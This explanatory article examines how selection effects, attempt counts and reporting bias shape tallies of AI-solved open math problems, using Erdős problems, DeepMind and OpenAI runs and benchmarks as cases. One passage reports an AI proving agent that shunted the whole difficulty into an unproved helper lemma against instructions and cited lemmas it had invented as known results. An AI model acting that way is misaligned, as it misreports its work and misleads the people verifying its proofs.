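# Selection effects in counts of AI-solved open problems

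## What the counts of AI-solved open problems record

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody is known to have settled by a proof or disproof. Specialists have tried to solve some of these problems for generations, but many more are modest questions that appeared near the end of a paper and have received little attention since. Since late 2025, AI companies, academics and hobbyists have credited AI systems, mostly large language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, with solving problems of both sorts, and several groups keep running totals. A *count* is the number of open problems that a list, announcement or database credits AI systems with solving over some period.

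The count of AI-solved open problems depends partly on how many problems people gave to the systems, how often they tried each one, which problems they picked and which outcomes they made public. A rising count may well also be a sign of improving systems, as readers often assume.

### The Erdős problems database

Many of the counts rely on one website, erdosproblems.com. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions across more than a thousand papers, mainly in number theory and combinatorics (the study of finite structures such as networks and sets of points). Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023, at first for his own use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes his hope that modern techniques would clear up the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems.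 So Bloom expected from the start that some of the problems would be solved once somebody paid attention to them.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Erdős problems site had 1,179 problems in January 2026, 483 of them solved. The site had 652 open problems in August 2026, when Adamczewski and Bloom drew a benchmark from it for the research organisation Epoch AI (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The newest snapshot, in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, dates from 17 October 2026 and has 1,221 problems, of which 576 are resolved and 645 are not.

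These totals change for reasons unrelated to new mathematics. In the month-by-month history that Willems compiled, which starts in September 2025, the number of resolved problems rose by 224. That increase consists of 177 status changes to existing problems plus 54 problems that entered the database already solved, minus seven reversals and removals. Because the list grew by 229 problems, the number of unresolved problems also rose slightly, from 640 to 645. Status changes varied widely by month, with 28 in October 2025, 3 in November, 28 in January 2026 and 3 in June. The dates are those of database updates, and Willems warns that they don't link a change to a particular AI model, or to AI at all.

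The site uses "open" in a weaker sense than mathematicians usually do. Nobody can search the whole literature, and a solution may be in a paper that never mentions Erdős, uses different terminology, or proves a broader theorem that covers the problem as a special case. Feng and colleagues cite a working definition in which "open" means, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. Bloom's disclaimer describes the status as his current belief and asks readers to search for themselves before spending effort on a problem. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems listed as open.

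Even the number of open problems depends on which statuses count as open. The forum thread *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) lists six statuses besides plain "open", such as "falsifiable", for a problem that a finite counterexample would settle. Willems's October snapshot has 593 plainly open problems. Adding the verifiable and falsifiable ones, which the site colours the same red, makes 625, and all seven statuses together make 645.

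### Lists, announcements and benchmark scores

The best-known list of AI contributions is a wiki that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started for the Erdős problems. Its editors sort entries by what the AI did, how much a human helped, and whether comparable work already existed. The page stopped updating with data to 30 June 2026. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its senior authors, extracted the final totals in September:

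| Wiki category | Distinct problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | No significant human involvement; no comparable literature found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | No significant human involvement; comparable literature turned up afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | No significant human involvement; comparable literature known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
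| Literature search | 77 | AI helped look for earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | Somebody put a proof or result into machine-checkable form |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with exposition |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculation |

By the strictest reading, AI had solved at most 57 Erdős problems. Adding the two other categories without significant human involvement raises the limit to 118, and adding the collaborations raises it to 234. These sums are upper limits because one problem can appear in several categories. They also overcount solutions because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the underlying entries mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. The wiki does not record problems that people tried without success.

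Press figures tend to combine different kinds of AI help. According to a Scientific American passage reproduced by Human Progress, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column since October 2025. The passage attributes most of that help to literature search and mentions "at least two cases" of an original proof with little human input. Both figures are fair, but only the second counts cases where a model found new mathematics largely on its own.

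Laboratory announcements are a separate source, and the company decides what to publish and when. Some include the number of problems tried. Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. OpenAI gave no such number that month when it announced a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI's October 2026 release falls somewhere between. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems, with roughly half unverified at release. Jiang and colleagues counted 719 manuscripts in the catalogue a few days later, which is consistent with OpenAI's withdrawal of three over a shared sign error.

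Neither 722 out of 4,000 (18%) nor 372 out of 4,000 (9%) is the share of problems solved, because a family may contain several principal claims, consequences of one theorem, or alternative proofs of the same result, and because OpenAI chose what went into the catalogue.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) gathers open-problem records from research papers that disclose substantive use of AI. Thirty-six of the records concern problems first proposed in 2026, and 388 lack a year of proposal. The oldest fully resolved entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, a question from 1913. Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the entry presumably marks a new or newly formalized proof, but the table of open problems still lists it with the outcome "proved".

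Benchmark makers instead choose a *fixed problem set* before running any system and report results for every problem in it. The open-problems part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* consists of questions that had no known solution when posed and whose answers a purpose-built program can check. One question asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places). Liu reports that three researchers working with Claude announced such a matrix in August 2026. FrontierMath Erdős asks for formal proofs of 68 selected conjectures. Both benchmarks still score systems by counting solved problems, but they also report the number of problems tried.

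### Formal proof and Lean

A *formal proof* is a proof written in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Most of this work uses the language Lean. A human or machine author writes the statement and the proof as code, drawing on Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and theorems, and a small program called the kernel checks that the conclusion follows from the axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the exact statement in the file holds, given those axioms. The kernel does not check whether that statement is the one Erdős meant, or whether anybody proved it before. Lean also lets an author leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", and a dishonest author could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used Comparator, a checker that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows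 only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel.

Counting only what Lean has checked would give another total. Willems found Lean solutions for 318 Erdős problems in October 2026. The site still listed five of these as unresolved, since a Lean file can arrive before a human has reviewed it. Another 263 problems were listed as resolved but had no Lean solution.

### From attempts to an expected count

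An *attempt* is one run of one system on one problem under a stated *budget*, which limits money, computation and time. It ends in a claimed solution or in none. The *denominator* is all the problems and attempts, including failures, that the solved problems must be compared with. The *success rate* is the number of successes divided by either the number of problems or the number of attempts. If a system tries ten problems five times each and solves two of them once each, its success rate is 20% by problem and 4% by attempt.

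The *solve probability*, p, is the chance that a given system solves a given problem in one attempt under a given budget. Nobody observes p directly. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on their 68 conjectures, with some variation in budget and set-up. It disproved one conjecture in all 6 attempts, proved another in 1 of 3, and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. Ignoring the variation in set-up, the 95% confidence interval for p is roughly 0.54 to 1 for the first conjecture and about 0.01 to 0.9 for the second.

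A *capability trend* is a change over time in the chance of solving problems of a given difficulty with a given budget and given human help. It is a statement about p. The count relates to p through an identity:

expected count = Σ r × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

The sum runs over all the problems that anybody tried, each with its own p, k and r. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The factor r is the chance that a success gets announced and accepted, which requires somebody to notice that the output is correct, check it, write it up and persuade others. Adding over problems needs no further assumption, because expected values add even when the problems are related.

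The formula doesn't include credited claims that later prove wrong or already known, which also add to the published count. When failures go unpublished, the count stays the same, but readers can't see k or the list of problems tried, which they need to estimate p from the count. This missing information is the harm in *reporting bias*, the tendency for successes to become public more often than failures.

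In a hypothetical list of 100 open problems, ten are *neglected problems*, meaning that few specialists have seriously tried them. These ten are easy for the system, which solves each with probability p = 0.2 per attempt. For the other ninety, p = 0.01. Somebody uses the system to attempt each problem once, and half of all successes become public.

| What changes | p (easy / hard) | k | r | Easy problems on the list | Expected count |
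|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 / 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.45 |
| A better system | 0.4 / 0.02 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.90 |
| A second attempt at each problem | 0.2 / 0.01 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.70 |
| Every success becomes public | 0.2 / 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.90 |
| A different list of 100 | 0.2 / 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 2.88 |

The system improved only in the second row. An observer who sees the count rise from one to three cannot tell which row applies, and even if nothing had changed, the count would be three or more about 17% of the time by chance. The causes are hardest to tell apart for hard problems, where p is small and 1 − (1 − p)^k is close to k × p. The expected count then depends almost entirely on the product of r, k and p, so a system that is half as likely to succeed on each attempt but gets twice as many attempts produces about the same number of solutions.

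The assumption of independent attempts is reasonable for separate runs with the same settings and no shared notes. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in every run, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom thought its six disproofs amounted to three distinct arguments, so the runs were at least not all copies of each other. The assumption is less reasonable for the way people actually work. Quanta Magazine describes how Liam Price, a hobbyist who has solved several Erdős problems with ChatGPT, passes one chat's solution to a fresh chat for checking and repeats this until something workable remains. This could count as one attempt or as ten. If it counts as ten, the later attempts build on the earlier ones, and a formula that uses the first attempt's success probability p for all of them will understate his chances.

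Using an average p for the whole list causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose p = 0 for half the problems and p = 0.2 for the other half, so that the average is 0.1. With ten attempts per problem, the formula with p = 0.1 predicts that the system will solve 65% of the list. The correct figure is 45%, because repeated attempts don't help on problems with p = 0.

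## How running a model on hundreds of problems favours the easy ones

On a real list of open problems, a system's chance of solving each one probably ranges from near certainty to practically zero, and nobody knows beforehand which problems it is likely to solve. One way to find out is a *batch run*, in which one system attempts every problem on a long list.

In a batch run, somebody puts a list of problems into a form that the system can read and sets a budget for each one. The system then attempts them all, usually unsupervised, and an automatic filter removes the failures. For formal proofs the filter is the Lean kernel, while for proofs in ordinary prose it may be another language model acting as a grader. Mathematicians check the few remaining proofs to see whether each one answers the intended question and whether somebody published it earlier. If 14 outputs out of 700 pass the filter,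 the mathematicians read only those 14. This saves them work, which makes batch runs attractive, but it also means that everyone afterwards sees only the problems that the system could solve.

### A worked example

This example uses a hypothetical list of 700 problems, the same number as in Feng and colleagues' batch run over Erdős problems, with made-up solve probabilities. "Easy" means easy for the particular system being run, under its particular budget.

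| Class | Problems | Solve probability | Solved, one attempt each | Solved, ten attempts each | Solved, one attempt, every probability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 10% | 10 | 65.1 | 20 |
| Medium | 300 | 1% | 3 | 28.7 | 6 |
| Hard | 300 | 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Total | 700 | | 13.0 | 94.1 | 26.1 |

With one attempt each, the system solves about 13 problems, and 10 of those 13 come from the easy seventh of the list. Bayes' rule gives the share directly:

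P(easy | solved) = P(solved | easy) × P(easy) / P(solved) = 0.1 × (100/700) / (13.03/700) ≈ 0.77

Easy problems make up 14% of the list but 77% of the solutions. The list has three times as many medium problems as easy ones, but each easy problem is ten times as likely to be solved as a medium one, so ten easy problems are solved for every three medium ones.

The result doesn't depend on having three neat classes. Each problem reaches the solved pile with its own probability p, so a problem with twice the p has twice the weight there:

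average p among solved problems = Σp² / Σp = m + v/m

Here m is the average of p over the whole list and v is its variance. A variance can't be negative, so the solved problems are on average at least as easy as the whole list, and the two averages are equal only if every problem has the same p. In the example, the average p is 1.9% for the list and 7.9% for the solved problems. The formula applies to strong systems too. They solve harder problems, but the problems they solve are still easier for them, on average, than the list as a whole.

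The success rate also depends on how the list was drawn up. If someone had removed the 300 hard problems before the run, the system would still have solved 13 of the remaining 400, and the success rate per problem would have risen from 1.9% to 3.3% with the same model and practically the same solutions.

### Many attempts at each problem

Ten independent attempts at each problem give about 94 solutions, seven times as many as one attempt each with the same model. Each of the hundred easy problems has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of remaining unsolved after ten attempts, so the system solves about 65 of them. A much better model, with twice the chance of solving each problem, would solve only about 26 problems on this list with one attempt each.

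Extra attempts also change which problems get solved. With ten attempts, easy problems make up 69% of the solutions. With a hundred, roughly two thirds of the approximately 293 solutions are to medium problems. A count from many attempts is therefore larger and includes more of the harder problems, which makes it look even more like progress in the model. The gain from each attempt does shrink, from about 12 solutions for the second to fewer than 7 for the tenth.

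All of this assumes that each attempt at a problem has an independent chance of success. If the system instead solves the same 13 problems every time and never solves the other 687, more attempts add no solutions. A single batch run can't show whether a 10% success rate on the easy class means that the system has a 10% chance of solving each easy problem or that it always solves the same 10% of them.

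A second run distinguishes the two versions. If luck decides, the second run again solves about 13 problems, but on average only one of them is a repeat (Σp² = 1.03). If outcomes are fixed, it solves the same 13. Comparing two runs over the same list is therefore an easy way to estimate how many more problems the same system could solve with more runs.

Real systems are somewhere in between, and attempts can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics. *h1*, an October 2026 paper on automated theorem proving, includes 16 runs on Erdős problem 125, all of which ended when Lean timed out. The paper counts them as 16 failures, though they provide about as much evidence about the problem as one failure would. GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed on most of the conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom selected, which is closer to the version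 with fixed outcomes.

### The search over 353 Erdős statements

Google DeepMind's May 2026 result, which resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, came from a batch run of this sort. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes the system, AlphaProof Nexus. It starts from a Lean file with the target statement and a "sorry" in place of the proof. Copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the file in long sessions, called episodes, using Lean's error messages to guide the next edit. The unfinished proofs go into a shared pool, where a cheaper model ranks them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The ranking influences which ones the system develops further. AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier system for olympiad problems, fills in smaller gaps. For yes-or-no questions, the agent may choose either answer. The search ends when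 the system completes a proof or after 3,000 episodes.

One attempt in this run was already a best-of-many search, because ten copies of the model worked in parallel and built on each other's notes, and only one of them had to succeed.

The list came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source repository of open problems that contributors have written as Lean statements. Google DeepMind maintains it, and its sources include the Erdős problems, the integer-sequence encyclopedia, Wikipedia, Ben Green's list of open problems and other collections. Tsoukalas and colleagues took every Erdős statement it held in early February 2026, so they didn't hand-pick the problems, but volunteers had already made some selection. A contributor can state a problem only if Lean's library has the necessary definitions or they are willing to write the missing ones, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards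 problems that suit Lean. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Conjectures* that number theory and combinatorics account for over half of all statements in the repository.

Firsching and colleagues also write that they try to state the simplest open variant of a conjecture as well as the more general form. This is sensible practice for a library, and it puts easier targets on the list. It also means that the 353 are statements, with parts and variants of one problem entered separately. The nine that the agent resolved belong to seven problems, which Adamczewski and Bloom went through one by one:

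| Erdős problem | What the agent resolved | Standing of the whole problem | Successes in ten later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Parts (i) and (ii) of three | Open | 8 and 9 |
| 26 | A variant posed by Tenenbaum | Settled | 10 |
| 125 | The question, read as being about lower density | Settled | 5 |
| 138 | A variant | Open | 10 |
| 152 | The question | Settled | 1 |
| 741 | Parts (i) and (ii) | Marked solved, but one reading of (i) is open | 9 and 10 |
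| 846 | The question | Settled | 10 |

Adamczewski and Bloom class four of the seven problems (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously resolved. The same run can therefore be counted as solving nine, seven, five (with problem 741) or four, depending on the definition of a solved Erdős problem. Among the nine statements, the answer to part (ii) of problem 12 implies the answer to part (i). The success rate by statement is 9 out of 353, or 2.5%. Calculating a rate by problem would require the number of distinct problems behind the 353 statements.

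Problem 138 is an example of a batch run resolving an easy statement within a hard problem. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in two colours has k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. The main question, whether W(k)^(1/k) grows without limit, is still open, and Bloom chose it for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. The agent resolved a side question that Erdős also posed, whether the gap between W(k) and W(k+1) grows without limit.

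The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers below W(k) that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour, and adds k more numbers one at a time. Each new number is red unless that would complete a red sequence of k + 1 evenly spaced numbers, in which case it is blue. This could fail only if the same new number, n, would extend both a red sequence of k numbers with spacing r and a blue one with spacing b. Each of those sequences must contain one of the numbers already added, so r and b are both less than k. Going back from n by b steps along the red sequence, or by r steps along the blue one, leads to n − rb, which would have to be both red and blue. Hence W(k+1) is at least W(k) + k. A student could follow this argument, and a specialist might presumably have found it in an afternoon.

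### How many more the same system would find

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent ten more times on each of the nine statements. It succeeded in 72 of these 90 reruns (last column of the table), so a second run would miss about 1.8 of the nine on average. Two runs of the same system over the same list are interchangeable, so the expected number of statements that only the first run solves equals the expected number that only the second solves. A second run over all 353 statements should therefore have found about two new ones. In the invented example, where luck mattered much more, a second run adds 12 to the first run's 13.

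The estimate of two is rough. Half of it comes from problem 152, which the agent solved in only one of ten reruns, and the reruns had a 48-hour limit and may have differed from the original search in other ways. The estimate is also a poor guide to how many problems would be solved over many more runs. Suppose that a hundred of the 353 statements each had a 1% chance of being solved in a run. One run would solve one of them on average and none 37% of the time, so the nine successes could easily include none of them. A hundred runs would solve about 63.

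Something like this may have happened with another part of the repository. Firsching and colleagues froze a set of 100 open statements from various sources and ran systems including AlphaProof Nexus on them with a modest budget, solving none. Contributors have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof. Three of the 17 already had solutions in the literature. Larger runs, other systems and human effort all contributed, so extra attempts alone don't explain the rise from 0 to 13 formal proofs.

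Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested simpler agents on the nine statements. Their basic agent consists of independent copies of Gemini that work with Lean's error messages, without a shared pool or AlphaProof. They ran it 100 times per statement and grouped the runs to see how often a batch of one, three, six or ten would contain a success. The basic agent solved all nine. With groups of ten, it succeeded in every group on seven statements and in eight of the ten groups on problem 152. On problem 125 only one group contained a success, which suggests a solve probability of about 1% per run. Smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine, even with 100 runs each.

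This comparison has its own selection effect, because the basic agent ran only on the nine statements that the full agent had solved. The results therefore can't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344, which the full agent missed.

Some of the failures look systematic. In a random sample of unsolved problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the target in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved. It did this despite explicit instructions not to. In other cases, it relied on lemmas that it had made up but presented as known results. Further attempts by the same system would probably fail in the same ways, which is another reason to doubt that ten times as many attempts would produce close to ten times as many solutions.

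### What a solution costs

The published figure of a few hundred dollars per problem covers only the problems that the agent solved. It leaves out AlphaProof's computation, which cost about $60 per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that it also misses "the full cost of discovery", because the agent had to work through all 353 statements to find the tractable ones. *h1* also reports costs only for successes, so it gives no cost for problem 125, where all 16 runs timed out.

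For every statement that the agent resolved, it failed on about 38 others. If a failed search costs F dollars, the full cost of one solution is a few hundred dollars for the successful search plus 38 × F. If F were $300, a value chosen only for illustration, the total would be nearly $12,000 per resolved statement. F was probably higher than the cost of a success, because a failed search continues up to the limit of 3,000 episodes while a successful one stops early. Neither the few hundred dollars nor the $12,000 is an estimate of the cost of solving a particular Erdős problem, since most of the problems on the list might remain unsolved even with a very large budget.

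### The search over 492 integer-sequence conjectures

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the same agent on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences with notes on what people have proved or guessed about them. They prompted Gemini to select 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, asking for ones that were non-trivial and mathematically interesting, not famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". A Gemini-based agent translated these into Lean, and eight dropped out after a Lean upgrade. To guard against mistranslation, the proving agent first had to show that each formal definition reproduced the first few terms of its sequence.

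The agent proved 44 of the 492 conjectures (9%), and human reviewers found that all 44 were correctly formalized and previously unproven. Adamczewski (2026) points out in *OEIS Open* that the public repository holds only 38 of the proofs. The DeepMind team told him that solved conjectures cost about $10 each on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest few.

The success rate was more than three times that of the Erdős search. Gemini's preselection may explain part of the difference, because asking it for good candidates is an attempt to remove the hard problems, as in the invented example. The conjectures may also be easier than the Erdős problems. The 44 proofs are 1.7% of the full 2,649 conjectures, but the agent never tried the ones Gemini left out, so its success rate on the full set would have been at least 1.7%.

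Adamczewski later gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few simple tools, allowing one attempt each and at most $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, at about the same average cost per solution as the DeepMind run. Because the list was the same, its contents can't explain the rise from 44 to 147, but the model and the agent both changed.

He also found that the solve rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. On this list, that means the same model solves about 49 more conjectures for ten times the money. With k attempts, a system solves most of the problems whose p is well above 1/k and few of those whose p is well below it, so ten times as many attempts lower that boundary by a factor of ten. If spending ten times as much within one attempt works roughly like making ten attempts, the constant gain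 means that about a tenth of the list lies in each tenfold range of p, with no sharp edge between what the model can and cannot solve. The number of solved problems on such a list depends heavily on the budget.

### The value of sorting the list

A defender of batch runs can accept all of this and reply that finding the easy problems in a long list is useful work that people mostly don't do. To settle the same nine Erdős statements, a mathematician would have had to think about 353 of them, across several fields, and would have made no progress on nearly all. Few people would spend a year that way. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe identifying the tractable problems as "a significant computational investment", so the sorting was part of what the money paid for. Their run also supports the claim that people had left easy problems unsolved. The two questions they resolved from problem 12 date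 from 1970 and had been the subject of several papers, yet after the proofs came out somebody noticed that a small change to the construction in the original paper would have answered both.

The reply is right about the value of the work, and failed attempts can be useful too. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that unfinished proofs helped the mathematicians who worked with them to understand a problem, because Lean shows exactly which steps are missing. But the reply treats the count as a measure of work done, not of ability, and the easy problems on any list can add to the count only once.

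How well a batch run separates easy problems from hard ones also depends on the number of attempts. In the invented example, one attempt each leaves 90 of the 100 easy problems unsolved. A problem the system failed to solve still has a 13.1% chance of being easy, compared with 14.3% before the run, so a single failure is almost no guide to difficulty. After ten failures the chance is 5.8%, which helps somewhat in deciding where to look next. Readers can make this calculation only if the failures and the number of attempts are both public. For the Erdős search, anyone can recover most of this information, because the agent ran on every Erdős statement that was in a public repository on a known date, and the 344 failures are all of those statements except the nine it solved.

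## Why neglected problems are solved first

A mathematical problem can stay open because it is hard, so that competent attempts are likely to fail, or because it is neglected, so that few competent attempts have been made. A count of solved problems measures neither difficulty nor neglect, so solving a problem nobody had tried adds as much to it as solving one that a generation of specialists had failed to solve.

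A calculation shows how the two properties interact. Suppose each serious attempt by a specialist solves a problem with probability q. After n independent attempts, the problem is still open with probability (1 − q)^n. In a hypothetical collection, half the problems are easy for specialists (q = 0.3) and half are hard (q = 0.01). An AI system then makes one attempt at each problem still open, and solves 20% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones.

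| Earlier attempts by specialists | Easy problems among those still open | Solved by the AI system, per 50 open problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 26% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.8 |

The system solves more than six times as many untried problems as problems with ten failed attempts, even though it has no information about previous attempts.

The calculation assumes that problems specialists find easy are also easy for the system. If the system's strengths were unrelated to theirs, earlier human failures would not help predict its results, and it would solve both groups at the same rate. An AI solution to a problem that experts have long failed to solve is therefore stronger evidence of the system's ability than an average entry in the count. Either the system can do something that specialists can't easily do, or it is strong enough to solve problems that are hard for everyone.

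### What a problem's age shows

The formula doesn't include the problem's age. A question posed in 1950 that nobody has tried has n = 0, the same as an untried question posed last week.

Tao notes in the caveats on his wiki, as summarised in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem that an AI system solves after 50 years therefore hasn't necessarily "resisted all human efforts" in that time. He also warns about incomplete literature searches and unreported failures. In January 2026, he estimated that 1–2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the day to solve with minimal human help. That was 7 to 14 of about 700 open problems. By the end of June the wiki listed 57 in its "AI standalone" category,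 though that figure is an upper limit and includes some earlier results. Better models, more attempts and an estimate that was too low could all have contributed to the difference.

There is some evidence that attention can get problems solved without much help from AI. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the recent run of AI solutions. That is between five and six a month, compared with about 13 a month in the later period that Willems covers. The comparison is rough because both figures include some problems that had been solved years earlier and only needed somebody to find or check the proof, but people were clearly making progress on the list before AI systems began contributing.

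### Why AI users end up with neglected problems

Proof length is one reason. In the Nature feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in May that current models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages, and that Google's internal models might reach ten. If a much-studied problem had a four-page proof by standard techniques, somebody would probably have found it. Short, standard proofs, the kind the models could write, are therefore most likely to remain undiscovered for problems that few people have studied.

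A short statement helps too, because a user can paste it into a chat window or translate it into Lean. There is little to know about a neglected problem beyond its statement, so a hobbyist starts almost level with a professional. Working on a problem with an active literature also requires knowing the latest partial results and which approaches are known to fail. Erdős problems also come mostly from fields that have suited language models better than others.

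Users' habits also favor neglected problems. Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that the model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. This presumably works better on obscure problems than on famous conjectures, which the model's training data repeatedly describes as unsolved.

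In a January 2026 post, Tao described "an empirical tradeoff" between how much the AI did and how difficult or novel the solution was. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly used a standard technique, and in many cases somebody later found a very similar result in the literature. Next in difficulty and novelty were AI modifications of existing solutions, such as turning a partial result into a full one. Moderately complicated and novel solutions came from people and AI tools working together. The difficult research papers were mostly traditional human work, with AI helping on secondary tasks such as code and references.

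In a follow-up post that The Decoder describes, Tao attributed this partly to a selection effect. Autonomous workflows scale well, so people use them on the many obscure problems, which often have straightforward solutions. Suppose a system solved 2% of problems, whatever their difficulty and whether or not humans helped. If it ran unaided on 500 obscure problems and mathematicians used it on 50 difficult ones they cared about, the expected result would be ten autonomous solutions to obscure problems and one collaborative solution to a difficult problem. Autonomous solutions would be associated with simpler problems even though autonomy had no effect on the success rate.

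Tao said "partly" because he thought human help did matter on harder problems, where people plan the strategy and the model supplies calculations or pieces of the proof. The posts date from January. Four months later, an AI solved a famous problem autonomously, which did not fit the tradeoff.

### Bloom's doubts about his own database

Bloom has criticised the use of his site as a benchmark for AI progress. He explains in his benchmark paper with Adamczewski that the problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had already put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the site made them popular. The solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

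The site thus helped end the neglect that had made these problems easy targets. AI systems have solved some of the obscure problems, as Bloom had hoped. A count that rises because obscure problems are being solved should rise more slowly once they run out, unless the systems also start solving the difficult ones.

He tried to pick difficult problems in advance when he chose his 68 conjectures. He required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and most of the problems had received a great deal of attention over the past few decades. He estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026. He doesn't claim that all 68 are hard, because even a famous problem can have a surprisingly simple solution, such as a small change to existing methods that everybody missed.

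### A system that picks its own problems

*An automated proof that R(B_8, B_10) = 37* (Kalfus and Lidický, 2026) describes AutoMath, a program by Jeremy Kalfus that chooses its own problems. It uses existing language-model agents, mainly GPT-5.4 Codex for this proof, to search for open problems and queue promising ones. It then chooses one or more to attempt, records the attempts in a registry and passes successful outputs to separate checking stages. Nobody has to choose a problem or steer the proof, but people still have to check the final claim.

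AutoMath found a proof about "book" graphs in about 30 minutes, including the time spent choosing the problem. The book B_t is t triangles that share one edge. R(B_8, B_10) is the smallest n such that every graph on n points either contains B_8 or has a B_10 among its missing edges. Earlier results had narrowed this number to 37 or 38. The upper limit came from a 1978 theorem, and the lower one from work that Lidický and three co-authors published in 2025.

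The proof assumes that some graph on 37 points contains neither book and counts its triangles in two ways. The counts are compatible only if every point has exactly 18 neighbours, every joined pair has 7 common neighbours and every unjoined pair has 10. The eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix (a table of 0s and 1s recording which points are joined) must add up to 0, but under these conditions they add up to −36. No such graph exists, so the answer is 37.

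The topic wasn't neglected, since people had worked on these numbers recently, but the remaining question was small, and a short argument with standard tools settled it. A program that looks for open problems it can solve will tend to find questions like this one. If Kalfus improved only the part that chooses problems, AutoMath would solve more problems without getting better at proofs. AutoMath's registry of attempts could supply the denominator for a success rate, but the paper describes only the successful run.

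### Famous problems that AI has solved

Bloom exempts three solved Erdős problems (#90, #146 and #183) from his criticism. He writes that all three were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers and partial results, and he calls their solution by AI "a watershed moment".

Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, recount that Erdős found a grid with n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs, only slightly more than n, and showed that no arrangement has more than a constant times n^(3/2). He conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better than the grid. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 reference book by Brass, Moser and Pach that calls the problem "possibly the best known" in combinatorial geometry.

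The OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs for some fixed ε greater than 0, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin later showed that ε can exceed 0.014. According to a passage of OpenAI's announcement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the company had not trained this general-purpose reasoning model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem, and was evaluating it on "a collection of Erdős problems". The solution to #90 therefore also came from a batch, and OpenAI didn't disclose the batch's size.

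This result impressed experts much more than earlier ones had. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the proof to the Annals of Mathematics "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, a critic of AI hype, called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself" (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem*, 2026).

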